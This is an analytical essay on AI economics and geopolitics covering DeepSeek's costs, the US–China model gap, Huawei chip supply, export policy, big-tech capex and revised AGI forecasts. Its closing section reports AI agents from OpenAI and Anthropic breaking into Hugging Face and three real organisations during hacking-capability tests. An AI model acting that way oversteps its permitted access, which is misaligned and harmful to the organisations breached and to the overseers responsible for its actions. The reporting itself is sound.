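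The cost usually quoted as "under $6 million" was for V3, the base model DeepSeek had released a month earlier. Training V3 took 2.788 million GPU hours on H800s, chips that Nvidia had weakened to meet American export rules. At a rental price of $2 per GPU hour, that comes to $5.576 million. Taboga (2026) notes in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that this figure left out earlier research and trial experiments. It also left out salaries and the further training that turned V3 into R1. Epoch AI estimated that this further training cost about $1 million, and DeepSeek later put the main part of it at $294,000.

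The figure is therefore the rent for one successful run and isn't comparable with a laboratory's annual budget. V3 was still cheap compared with other single runs. Stanford's AI Index put the computing cost of GPT-4 at about $79 million and of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B at $170 million, 30 times V3's cost. Some of the gap with Llama comes from the hourly rate used. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Llama took 30.84 million chip-hours, 11 times as many as V3, so Stanford's figure implies about $5.50 per chip-hour, compared with $2 for V3.

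Some people also doubted the chip-hours. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI claimed that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, Nvidia's unrestricted version of the chip, but couldn't talk about them because of export controls. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) lists the claim among its references.

Epoch AI checked DeepSeek's figures against the model's design. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run needed roughly 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The 2,048 chips that DeepSeek reported could have done this in 55 days at about 23 percent of their maximum speed. That rate is unimpressive, so hidden chips aren't needed to explain the run. Wang could still have been right about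 how many chips the company owned, since it didn't have to use all of them for one run.

V3's performance was also roughly in line with trends. Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* finds that models score about 12 percentage points higher on a test of graduate-level science for each tenfold increase in computing. Newer models, including R1, beat older ones trained with the same amount of computing, because methods keep improving. From GPT-4's release in March 2023 to V3's in December 2024, the cost of a leading training run fell from $79 million to $5.6 million on these figures, or about 4.5-fold a year. That is fast, but it doesn't imply a sudden breakthrough, because DeepSeek had developed most of the ingredients gradually during 2024. Epoch AI guessed that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American laboratories.

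### Two conclusions from one release

Investors took a week to react. On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares closed down 17 percent, while the S&P 500 lost 1.5 percent. The cost of V3 had been public since December, but according to Taboga, investors reacted when outside analyses and figures on R1's popularity began to circulate.

Investors feared that if a leading model cost so little, AI companies would need far fewer chips. Others concluded that China had caught up. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that R1 invalidated, "within a single news cycle", the belief that frontier AI needs massive, American-controlled computing. It also argues that export controls had backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to become efficient. Anyone who believes in the race would see a stronger rival as a reason to build more data centres, even though cheaper training is a reason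 to build fewer.

DeepSeek's chief executive had already said that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", which is a reason to doubt that chips no longer mattered. *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, which quotes him, concludes, more modestly, that export controls can't completely prevent a country from building models near the frontier. That seems right, but the controls may still have slowed China down.

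The fear that demand for chips would fall proved wrong, at least through mid-2026. If each task needs a tenth of the computing it did before, total demand falls only if people do fewer than ten times as many tasks. Taboga estimates that weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models, rose from 0.53 trillion tokens when R1 came out to 58 trillion in July 2026. OpenRouter may have grown faster than the whole market, but Nvidia's revenue also rose, from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later.

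The large American companies decided on their spending before this evidence was available. Within two weeks of the fall in Nvidia's shares, Microsoft had kept its plan to spend about $80 billion on data centres that fiscal year, and Meta had kept its plan for $60–65 billion of capital expenditure in 2025. Alphabet had announced about $75 billion and Amazon about $100 billion. Some of their executives argued that cheaper AI would attract more use. They turned out to be right, but they had reason to argue this anyway, because their companies had already committed to large building programmes.

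Washington acted as if China had come closer and chips were no less important than before. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China (David Feith of the Hudson Institute, testimony to a Senate committee, in *AI and the American Dream*, 2026). R1 may have had little to do with that decision. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), by the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), notes that on 20 January, the day DeepSeek released the model, Trump ordered officials to close loopholes in export controls.

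### Why measures of the lag differ

Analysts estimate the capability lag in months by taking the best Chinese score on some measure and finding when an American model first reached it. On Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale, Chinese models have lagged by an average of about seven months since 2023. The UK government's AI Security Institute found in mid-2026 that leading Chinese open-weight models performed like closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. For most of 2025, the institute had estimated a lag of six to ten months. The institute's comparison would miss a better Chinese model that its owner had kept closed.

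The shrinking percentage gap that Abiri cites comes from Stanford's AI Index, which instead compares the scores themselves. The scores came from a website where people vote for the better of two answers, and voters may not notice much difference between models on everyday questions.

The gap in percent and the gap in months can change independently. Suppose the leading American score is 150 and rises by 15 points a year, while the best Chinese score is 142.5. The gap is 5 percent, or six months. If American models had been improving by 30 points a year, the same 5 percent would be three months. Percentages also mislead when a test becomes too easy. If an American model scores 98 percent and a Chinese one 96, the gap looks trivial, although the Chinese model makes twice as many mistakes.

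Estimates of the gap also depend on which tasks are compared. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. It found the largest gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more. It also found that one American model matched DeepSeek's best at a 35 percent lower cost on average, which is hard to reconcile with the reputation for low cost that DeepSeek had gained in January.

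These measures don't count how many copies of a model a country can run. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in one year as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A company with little computing power can stay close to its competitors on benchmarks by using that power efficiently, but it can run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers.

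### Copying from American models

Distillation makes the lag harder to interpret, because some of a Chinese model's score may come from training on an American model's outputs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct about 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed roughly 3.4 million of these to Moonshot. On 8 September the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation activities", according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. Beijing rejected the claims and said that many AI companies use distillation. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that it used such data to train its latest model.

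Taboga explains why copying might improve test scores more than practical ability. A model trained by copying learns from situations its teacher model reached, but in use its own mistakes also lead it into situations that this training didn't cover. If it departs from the teacher's path on 1 percent of steps, the chance of at least one departure is about 10 percent in a ten-step task and 63 percent in a hundred-step task. Training by trial and error includes recovering from mistakes. Chinese developers can add such training themselves, as DeepSeek did with R1, so evidence of copying doesn't rule out that a model was also trained this way.

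If distillation accounts for much of China's progress, a short lag is weaker evidence that China could take the lead, because a developer that learns from a better model's answers has less to learn as it catches up. Faster American progress might also help Chinese developers by giving them better models to copy. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told The Korea Times that Washington, after years of controlling chips, may also have to think about the outputs of American models as a form of technology transfer.

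### Kimi K3 from July to September

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It ranked third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge. Shen (2026) reported in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that analysts thought K3 could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks". An executive quoted by NDTV predicted that the gap would soon disappear.

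David Sacks, who is no longer at the White House, called the Chinese AI model Kimi K3 worrying, according to Mediafax's *Kimi K3, noul model AI al chinezilor, zguduie piața*. He complained that American politicians were banning data centres and adding regulations while China sped up. His argument depends on K3 being part of a lasting trend, since one strong model would hardly justify changing the rules on data centres.

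By mid-September K3 had fallen to ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. The July ranking had been correct, and K3 hadn't become worse. But it was a mistake to treat one release as a forecast, because a new Chinese model ranks highest just after its launch, before American companies release their next ones. A lag in months is a better summary than either rank, since the fall to ninth can also mislead. A few models with nearly equal scores can push another down several places.

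K3 also came second on a benchmark of long office projects. Taboga's argument suggests that distillation helps less as tasks get longer, so this result is evidence that Moonshot did more than copy Claude, though copying may still have helped. Some other rankings deserve less weight because they came from Moonshot's own benchmark presentation, as The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model* shows.

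K3 wasn't especially cheap. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, half as much as OpenAI charged for GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 used about twice as many tokens as the typical model. Running the whole Artificial Analysis test suite cost $2,437 with K3, 29 percent less than with GPT-5.6 Sol but almost four times as much as with xAI's Grok 4.5.

Investors seem to have noticed the difference from R1. Nvidia's shares fell 4.6 percent around the release, while shares in Moonshot's Chinese rivals fell further, Zhipu's by 35 percent and MiniMax's by 17 percent. Taboga cautions that other news affected share prices in both episodes, including a war and a wider fall in chip stocks in July 2026.

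Within days of the release, Moonshot temporarily stopped taking new subscribers because it couldn't serve them all. A model can be close to the American frontier while the company behind it lacks the chips to sell it widely.

### How many chips Huawei can make

Nvidia wanted to sell in China when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in September 2025 that the country was "nanoseconds behind" in chips. American officials assumed that Huawei was becoming a strong competitor, but The Express Tribune (2026) called that assumption weak.

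Comparing whole systems gives the claim some support. Huawei's CloudMatrix links 384 chips into one fast network, while a standard Nvidia rack links 72, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best with such systems. But as IFP points out, anyone can connect more chips, so it is more useful to compare computing power per dollar and how many chips each company can make.

Forecasters convert different chips into a common unit, such as the number of Nvidia B300s or H100s with the same processing power. The table gives three estimates for 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes very high production to test whether that would change its conclusion.

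| Source | Huawei's output in 2026 | Relative size |
|---|---|---|
| IFP, October 2025 | 62,000–160,000 B300-equivalents | 1–2% of American companies' 6.89 million |
| CFR, December 2025 | 2 million chips, on very high assumptions | 4% of Nvidia's computing power |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100-equivalents | Under 4% of Nvidia's computing power |

Total computing power depends on the power of each chip as well as the number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, each with about a seventh of the power, so its total is roughly 1/25 of Nvidia's. Huawei does better in memory bandwidth, which is how fast a chip can move data and often matters more for running a finished model than for training one. Poor software reduces the chips' performance in practice. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but couldn't complete a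 run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's.

The low end of IFP's range, 62,000, comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, and the high end, 160,000, comes from Bloomberg. SemiAnalysis had the highest estimate for 2025, at 146,000, but expected production to fall. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* also forecast that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would soon have enough capacity to make Huawei's processors. Someone who read only that forecast might have expected Huawei to catch up quickly.

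The tighter limit is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Of the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects in 2026, about 510,000 depend on memory that Huawei stockpiled from abroad or smuggled in. Another 750,000 use a slower kind of memory. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

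These forecasts could be too high because, like the 1957 forecasts of Soviet missiles, they rest mostly on models of what factories can produce. As of October 2025, every Huawei AI chip that outsiders were known to have taken apart contained a processor from Taiwan and memory from South Korea. The forecasts could also be too low. SMIC aims to increase its advanced production fivefold in two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, although many of its chips are defective. Even under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2030 output to be only 12 to 18 percent of Nvidia's 2028 output.

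Huawei's output is only part of China's supply. In one of IFP's scenarios, Chinese companies produce the equivalent of 167,000 B300s in 2026, and smugglers bring in 4 percent of American production, or about 276,000 more. The smuggling would cut the American advantage in newly made chips from 31-fold to about 11-fold. Feith cites an estimate that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total computing power by the end of 2025. An official who knew Huawei's exact output could therefore still badly underestimate the computing power available to Chinese laboratories.

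### Using the estimates to argue about exports

A high estimate of Huawei's ability to supply AI chips supports selling American chips to China. If Huawei can supply Chinese companies anyway, a ban denies them little and gives Huawei customers, revenue and experience. A low estimate supports stricter controls, because Chinese companies would then have no good substitute for American chips.

For example, suppose Chinese companies want a million chips and Huawei can make 160,000. If Nvidia sells them 500,000, Huawei still sells everything it makes, and China has 660,000 chips instead of 160,000. If Huawei could make the full million, the same sale would take half of Huawei's market and leave China with no more chips than before. IFP thinks the real situation resembles the first case, and adds that Beijing would keep buying from Huawei to support the company. Feith used IFP's figures to urge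 Congress to tighten controls on chips and on the machines that make them.

People can also accept a low estimate and still favour sales. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, agrees that Chinese chips may lag. It argues that Beijing wants a protected home market for its own companies and that the American ban "had been achieving exactly what China wanted". It also says that selling the H200, an older Nvidia chip, wouldn't squander the American lead. Part of this disagreement is about timing, because chips sold now help Chinese laboratories immediately, whereas any damage to Huawei would appear over years.

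The Trump administration's decisions on chip exports to China don't follow the estimates closely. It blocked Nvidia's H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. In October, IFP collected five estimates of Huawei's output for 2025, none above 4 percent of American production. In November, Trump refused to let Nvidia sell advanced Blackwell chips, its newest line at the time, and that refusal fits a low estimate of Huawei's output. But on 8 December he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, as CFR's *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China* recounts.

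The H200 was still about 30 percent more powerful than Huawei's best chip, and Huawei didn't expect to match it until late 2027, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). The day before the announcement, IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) had warned that unrestricted sales would shrink the American advantage in computing power produced in 2026. Without exports or smuggling, the US would have 21 to 49 times as much of it as China; with unlimited sales, it might have as little as 1.2 times as much.

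The Commerce Department's January 2026 rule required officials to review each export licence rather than allowing unrestricted sales. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could permit up to a million chips. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so a million H200s would have slightly more processing power than all the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

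An official who believed the low estimates might have judged that the United States could safely sell H200 chips to China. But other motives explain the timing at least as well. The administration would collect 25 percent on the sales, according to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*. BISI's *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China* points to pressure from Chinese restrictions on mineral exports. Nvidia had also lobbied to sell chips to China. These motives don't depend on how many chips Huawei can make, so a better estimate might not have changed the decision.

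China had received no H200s by April 2026, partly because of the American licensing terms and perhaps because Beijing wanted its companies to buy from Huawei. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) relays a report that Huawei was on track for the largest share of the Chinese market, with AI chip revenue rising from $7.5 billion to $12 billion. The $12 billion is about 15 percent of what Nvidia took in during one quarter that spring. Huawei could lead the Chinese market, which Nvidia was barely able to enter, and still be years behind Nvidia.

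## The compute buildup after AI forecasts were revised

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft's capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets, rose from about $80 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Over that period, many forecasters and officials came to expect powerful AI later than before, and then sooner again. The estimate in this case is mainly about the technology, specifically how soon AI will do work that people are now paid to do.

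The capex of these four companies is a reasonable stand-in for the whole buildup. Together with Oracle, they owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Amazon's capex also pays for warehouses, but 72 percent of it went to its cloud business in 2025.

### Forecasts that moved later

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model had improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The news mattered because the case for very large data centres rested on scaling, the steady improvement of models as companies trained them with more computing power. But running models also takes computing power, and OpenAI had recently released its first reasoning model, o1, which did better the longer it computed before answering.

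OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4. Many users had expected a leap comparable to GPT-4's and found only a modest improvement on models OpenAI had released months earlier. GPT-5 did better in measurements by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released less than six months before GPT-5. Users seem to have been disappointed partly because the name had led them to expect more.

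Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser, went further and called the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong". A weak release can disprove a forecast that AGI would arrive by that date, but it can't show that AGI is far away. The administration's Action Plan had turned to spreading American technology before GPT-5 came out and, according to Transformer, called for fast-tracking AI infrastructure. An official who stopped believing in imminent AGI could therefore support the same data centres for a different reason.

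The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also came to expect slower progress. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over all coding and develop into superintelligence during 2027. By the end of 2025, its co-author Daniel Kokotajlo put the median date for an "automated coder" at late 2029. The group defines this as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Some news articles misunderstood how the forecasts had changed, and in January 2026 the group explained that the change had been gradual, according to Longterm Wiki.

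Weeks later, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the events the scenario places in 2027 would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. The scenario came out 21 months before January 2027, and at 65 percent of its pace those 21 months become 32, which would move the start to December 2027. By July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo had used later data to raise their estimate to about 75 percent, which would bring the start forward to August 2027.

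### Spending over the same two years

Fitzgerald (2026) adds up the four companies' capex each quarter in *Follow the CAPEX*, on his blog Platformonomics, including finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat as purchases. The table combines his reports. Its figures for the last quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025 are calculated from the growth rates he gives.

| Quarter | Capex, $ billion | Change on previous quarter | Forecasts and evidence about AI |
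|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | about 80 | – | Reports that scaling is slowing |
| Q1 2025 | 77 | −3% | DeepSeek releases R1 |
| Q2 2025 | about 97 | +25% | *AI 2027* appears |
| Q3 2025 | 114 | +18% | GPT-5 disappoints many users |
| Q4 2025 | 128 | +12% | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder is late 2029 |
| Q1 2026 | 133 | +4% | Progress at about 65% of the *AI 2027* pace |
| Q2 2026 | 172 | +29% | Kokotajlo's median moves to mid-2028 |
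| Q3 2026 | 210 | +22% | Estimate of the pace rises to about 75% |

Spending grew more slowly while forecasts were moving later, from the summer of 2025 to early 2026, and faster once they moved earlier. However, data centres take too long to build for quarterly spending to respond this closely to forecasts. In spring 2025 Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors that lead times ran from two or three years up to seven, according to Platformonomics (2025). Meta's spending also fell in the first quarter of both 2025 and 2026, apparently because of how it budgets.

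Changes in the companies' plans are better evidence. EMARKETER's *GenAI arms race* (2025) reports that Alphabet raised its planned 2025 spending from $75 billion to $85 billion. In October, when it reported its first results after GPT-5's release, Alphabet raised the figure again, to $91–93 billion. Meta raised the lower end of its plan that month, and Alphabet, Amazon and Meta all expected to spend more in 2026.

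The four companies spent a total of $416 billion in 2025, up from $251 billion in 2024, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. Fortune (2026) puts the 2025 total at about $410 billion. Their combined planned spending for 2026 rose from at least $640 billion at the start of the year to $695–725 billion in April and $720–740 billion in October.

Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) shows that part of the increase paid for more expensive components. In April Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its planned $190 billion in spending to higher prices. If price increases accounted for the same share at all four companies, their spending would rise by about 52 percent in 2026 without them, instead of 75 percent. In July Amazon raised its plan from $200 billion to $220 billion because of memory costs, so the additional $20 billion probably bought little extra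 capacity.

Accounting changes can also make capex figures misleading. In July Microsoft lowered its planned capex to $175 billion without planning to build less, because a new assumption about how long buildings last moved some leases out of the total. In October it cut another $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. Microsoft didn't attribute either reduction to a lower forecast of what AI can do.

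### Microsoft's pause

In late 2024 Microsoft slowed construction and gave up leases on gigawatts of data-centre capacity. By spring 2025 it was telling investors that its capital spending would grow more slowly in the fiscal year starting that July. Of the four companies' decisions, Microsoft's came closest to a response to talk of a scaling slowdown.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, partly supported that reading. He said the company had to be ready for the "shape of demand" to change, citing the growing use of computing power when a model answers. That is a reason to build different data centres in different places, but not obviously to build fewer. Microsoft was also renegotiating its exclusive relationship with OpenAI, so it may have expected to supply less of OpenAI's capacity. Fitzgerald still regards the episode as unexplained.

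Microsoft abandoned its forecast of slower growth in October 2025, again soon after GPT-5's poor reception. It said demand was well ahead of its capacity, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2025). Its spending nevertheless fell 15 percent in the first quarter of 2026, and Fitzgerald seems to blame the earlier pause, since a company that stops ordering has to queue again. A manager who doubts a forecast therefore has a reason not to slow down, because speeding up again may take a long time.

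### Forecasts that moved earlier again

Models improved quickly in 2026. METR's estimate of task length was about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tests. The best score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve, rose from 0.5 percent in March to 62.7 percent in September, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test.

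In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. A commenter on the LessWrong copy pointed out that the group's timelines now lay between its original ones and those of late 2025, so the update had reversed only part of the earlier revision.

Other forecasters still expected AGI much later. In June the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, reported that its median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. Its definition is demanding, since AI must outperform very good professionals in every job that isn't mainly physical. But the institute also found that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

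The largest change came in November 2026, after METR studied Anthropic from the inside. METR estimated that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, that means AI alone multiplied the pace by 2<sup>0.8</sup>, or about 1.7. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that this speed-up is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They now think that, unless someone deliberately slows development, 2027 will probably bring AI researchers that a company would choose on their own over the best human researchers working without AI.

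This is consistent with the finding that progress had run at about 75 percent of the scenario's pace, because progress that started slowly can be behind schedule and still be moving faster than planned.

Naam disputes the evidence behind such forecasts in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can grade, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work. He finds that the length of tasks OpenAI's systems completed 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. He makes little use of Anthropic's data because the company hasn't released comparable detail.

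METR saw Anthropic's data, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the published report. Outsiders therefore can't check that analysis, which might be the best answer to Naam's argument. Mowshowitz accepts METR's finding, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent and worries that some people are overreacting. Even if Naam is right about real work, Krishnan's claim that events had disproved the idea of imminent AGI now looks premature.

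### Why a later date changed so little

A server has to earn back its cost within about six years, the useful life that Alphabet generally assumes. Suppose one costs 100 at the end of 2025, earns 12 a year from work AI can already do, and would earn 60 a year once AI can replace programmers. If AI reaches that point in mid-2028, the server earns 30 before the change and 210 after it, for a total of 240. If AI reaches it at the end of 2029, the total is 168. Both exceed the server's cost, so a buyer who followed Kokotajlo's revisions would have bought it on either forecast. A buyer who thought the change would come after 2031 would expect it to earn only 72 and should not have bought it.

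If today's work brought in 20 a year, the server would earn 120 with no further progress, and the buyer could ignore the forecasts. The cloud companies present themselves as buyers in this position. Fitzgerald counts how often they mention superintelligence when they report results, and in October 2026 he found no mentions by Amazon or Alphabet.

The example leaves out interest and the chance that better chips will make the server obsolete early. In January 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI hardware was developing faster, according to Platformonomics. Faster progress can therefore hurt a company that has already bought chips, even though it raises demand for newer chips.

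### Customers

Google Cloud's revenue doubled in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its operating profit tripled to $11.1 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). The increase in revenue, about $62 billion at an annual rate, is large compared with Alphabet's 2025 capex of $91.5 billion, although some of the increase came from selling chips. Amazon said in July that it couldn't meet all its demand in 2026 and probably wouldn't in 2027 either, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026).

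Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI industry quoted in beSpacific's *Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta to spend $1 trillion in 2027 on AI* (2026), calls AI revenue pathetic and circular. He says Amazon's AI revenue of $15 billion a year is only 0.4 percent of its AI capex so far. That percentage compares one month's revenue with several years of capex, and a full year's revenue would be about 5 percent of the same capex.

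Zitron's point about concentration is stronger. He says Anthropic accounted for 80 percent of Amazon's AI revenue, and OpenAI for more than 71 percent of Microsoft's. Amazon and Microsoft have invested in these customers, which buy computing power partly because they expect AI to keep improving. A lower forecast could therefore reduce the cloud companies' sales even if their executives ignore AGI forecasts.

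Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #190*. Sam Altman said in November 2025 that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, but CNBC reported in February 2026 that the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on compute by 2030. The drop is smaller on an annual basis, from an average of $175 billion to about $120 billion if the second figure covers five years. In October TechCrunch reported that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

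### Commitments and competitors

*Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, including for chips, servers, electricity and video rights. That is more than four times its planned capex for the year, though not all of the commitments will count as capex. Alphabet had also signed $130.5 billion of leases that hadn't started and guaranteed $98.5 billion of other companies' obligations for data centres and power equipment. If the tenants of those data centres fail, Alphabet may have to pay their bills just when its own demand is falling.

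A company can't save money it already owes by halting construction, so existing contracts can make it cheap to finish a project, but they don't explain why spending keeps rising. About 60 percent of Alphabet's infrastructure spending goes on servers, which a company can stop ordering sooner than it can abandon a half-built data centre. Alphabet instead raised its 2026 spending plan by $20 billion during the year, mainly because suppliers were delivering capacity faster.

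Competition gives the companies a reason to risk investing too much rather than too little. In 2024 Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that underinvesting was a much greater risk for Google than overinvesting. He feared losing customers to Microsoft or Amazon, but his reasoning was the same as that of American analysts who had feared a Soviet missile attack. A lower forecast of AI progress weakens his argument only if all the companies accept it, because a company that cuts back alone could lose customers to competitors that don't.

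### Borrowed money

Until recently the four companies could pay for the buildup out of their own earnings, so they didn't need to persuade lenders that the forecasts were right. But Epoch AI found that capex at the four companies and Oracle was growing by about 70 percent a year, while their cash from operations was growing by 23 percent. It projected that capex would exceed that cash around the third quarter of 2026. If both trends continued for another year, capex would be 38 percent higher than cash from operations (1.70 ÷ 1.23 ≈ 1.38).

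In that quarter Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all spent more than their operations brought in. Alphabet issued $28.7 billion of debt and sold $12.4 billion of new shares. Its share price fell about 11 percent after it reported its results. The four companies and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of the year, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

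Smaller builders depend much more on outside money. Tunguz (2026) calculates that in the second quarter, cash from operations covered 155 percent of Microsoft's capex but only 12 percent of SpaceX's capex, most of which went to AI. Lenders could stop SpaceX's buildup long before they could stop Microsoft's. The next downward revision could therefore have more effect than those of 2025, even if the evidence for it is no stronger.

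Some of the borrowing doesn't appear in capex. Meta owns 20 percent of a $27 billion data-centre project in Louisiana, has committed to renting the buildings, and has promised the other investors a return if it doesn't renew the lease. Meta's finance chief said in October 2025 that the arrangement gave the company flexibility because its future needs were uncertain. The arrangement does give Meta flexibility, but the guarantee leaves the company with much of the risk.

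### Whether this is momentum

Investors who ignored the downward revisions of 2025 may well have been right. But momentum may still have driven the buildup, since a company that builds from habit also looks wise if customers happen to arrive. Similarly, the Soviet missile buildup made McNamara's last few hundred Minuteman missiles look more justified than they were by the forecasts he had when he ordered them. Whether momentum drove the compute buildup should be judged by what the companies knew in the autumn of 2025.

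Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft knew then that customers wanted more computing power than the companies could supply. They had an interest in saying so, but their cloud revenue supports the claim. They still had the same reason to build after the revisions, so their continued building doesn't count as momentum. The revisions also weren't clearly a correction, because evidence from 2026 overturned part of them.

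Meta's spending is harder to defend because the company has no large cloud business. Fitzgerald, who normally welcomes any capex, couldn't see in October 2025 how Meta would earn enough revenue to pay for its own. Meta had said that most of that year's capex supported its existing business, where better recommendations help it sell advertising. A year later, it said its Muse AI was very expensive to run and that profits depended on making it more than ten times as efficient. Meta was betting that the technology would improve, so a lower forecast should have made it more cautious.

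Strong demand doesn't yet prove that the buildup will be profitable. Servers that the companies bought in 2025 have to earn money until about 2031, and capex reduces reported profits only gradually over that time. Someone who said in 2025 that the companies were building too much could still be right about the returns, though not about the demand so far.

### Electricity

Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* calls energy supply and transmission the core constraint on data centres outside China. In Texas, requests to connect large users to the grid reached about 474 gigawatts, which led to an audit and a pause. The grid's record demand as of the end of 2023 was about 85 gigawatts. Amazon said it added more data-centre capacity than any other company in 2025, and its cloud business added 3.99 gigawatts that year, according to Platformonomics (2026). At that rate, adding 474 gigawatts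 would take it almost 120 years.

A queue of power requests is a poor forecast of how many data centres will be built. A developer can request power at several sites and build at only one, and may apply early to avoid losing its place in the queue. If utilities planned for the total requested, they could build power stations for data centres that will never exist. The audit and the pause addressed these requests, and could slow construction even if every AI forecast proved correct.

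### What did stop training

Safety incidents stopped some AI training in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then called a two-week pause in the trial-and-error training that prepares its newest models for release. It delayed its largest planned run of this training until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

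Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

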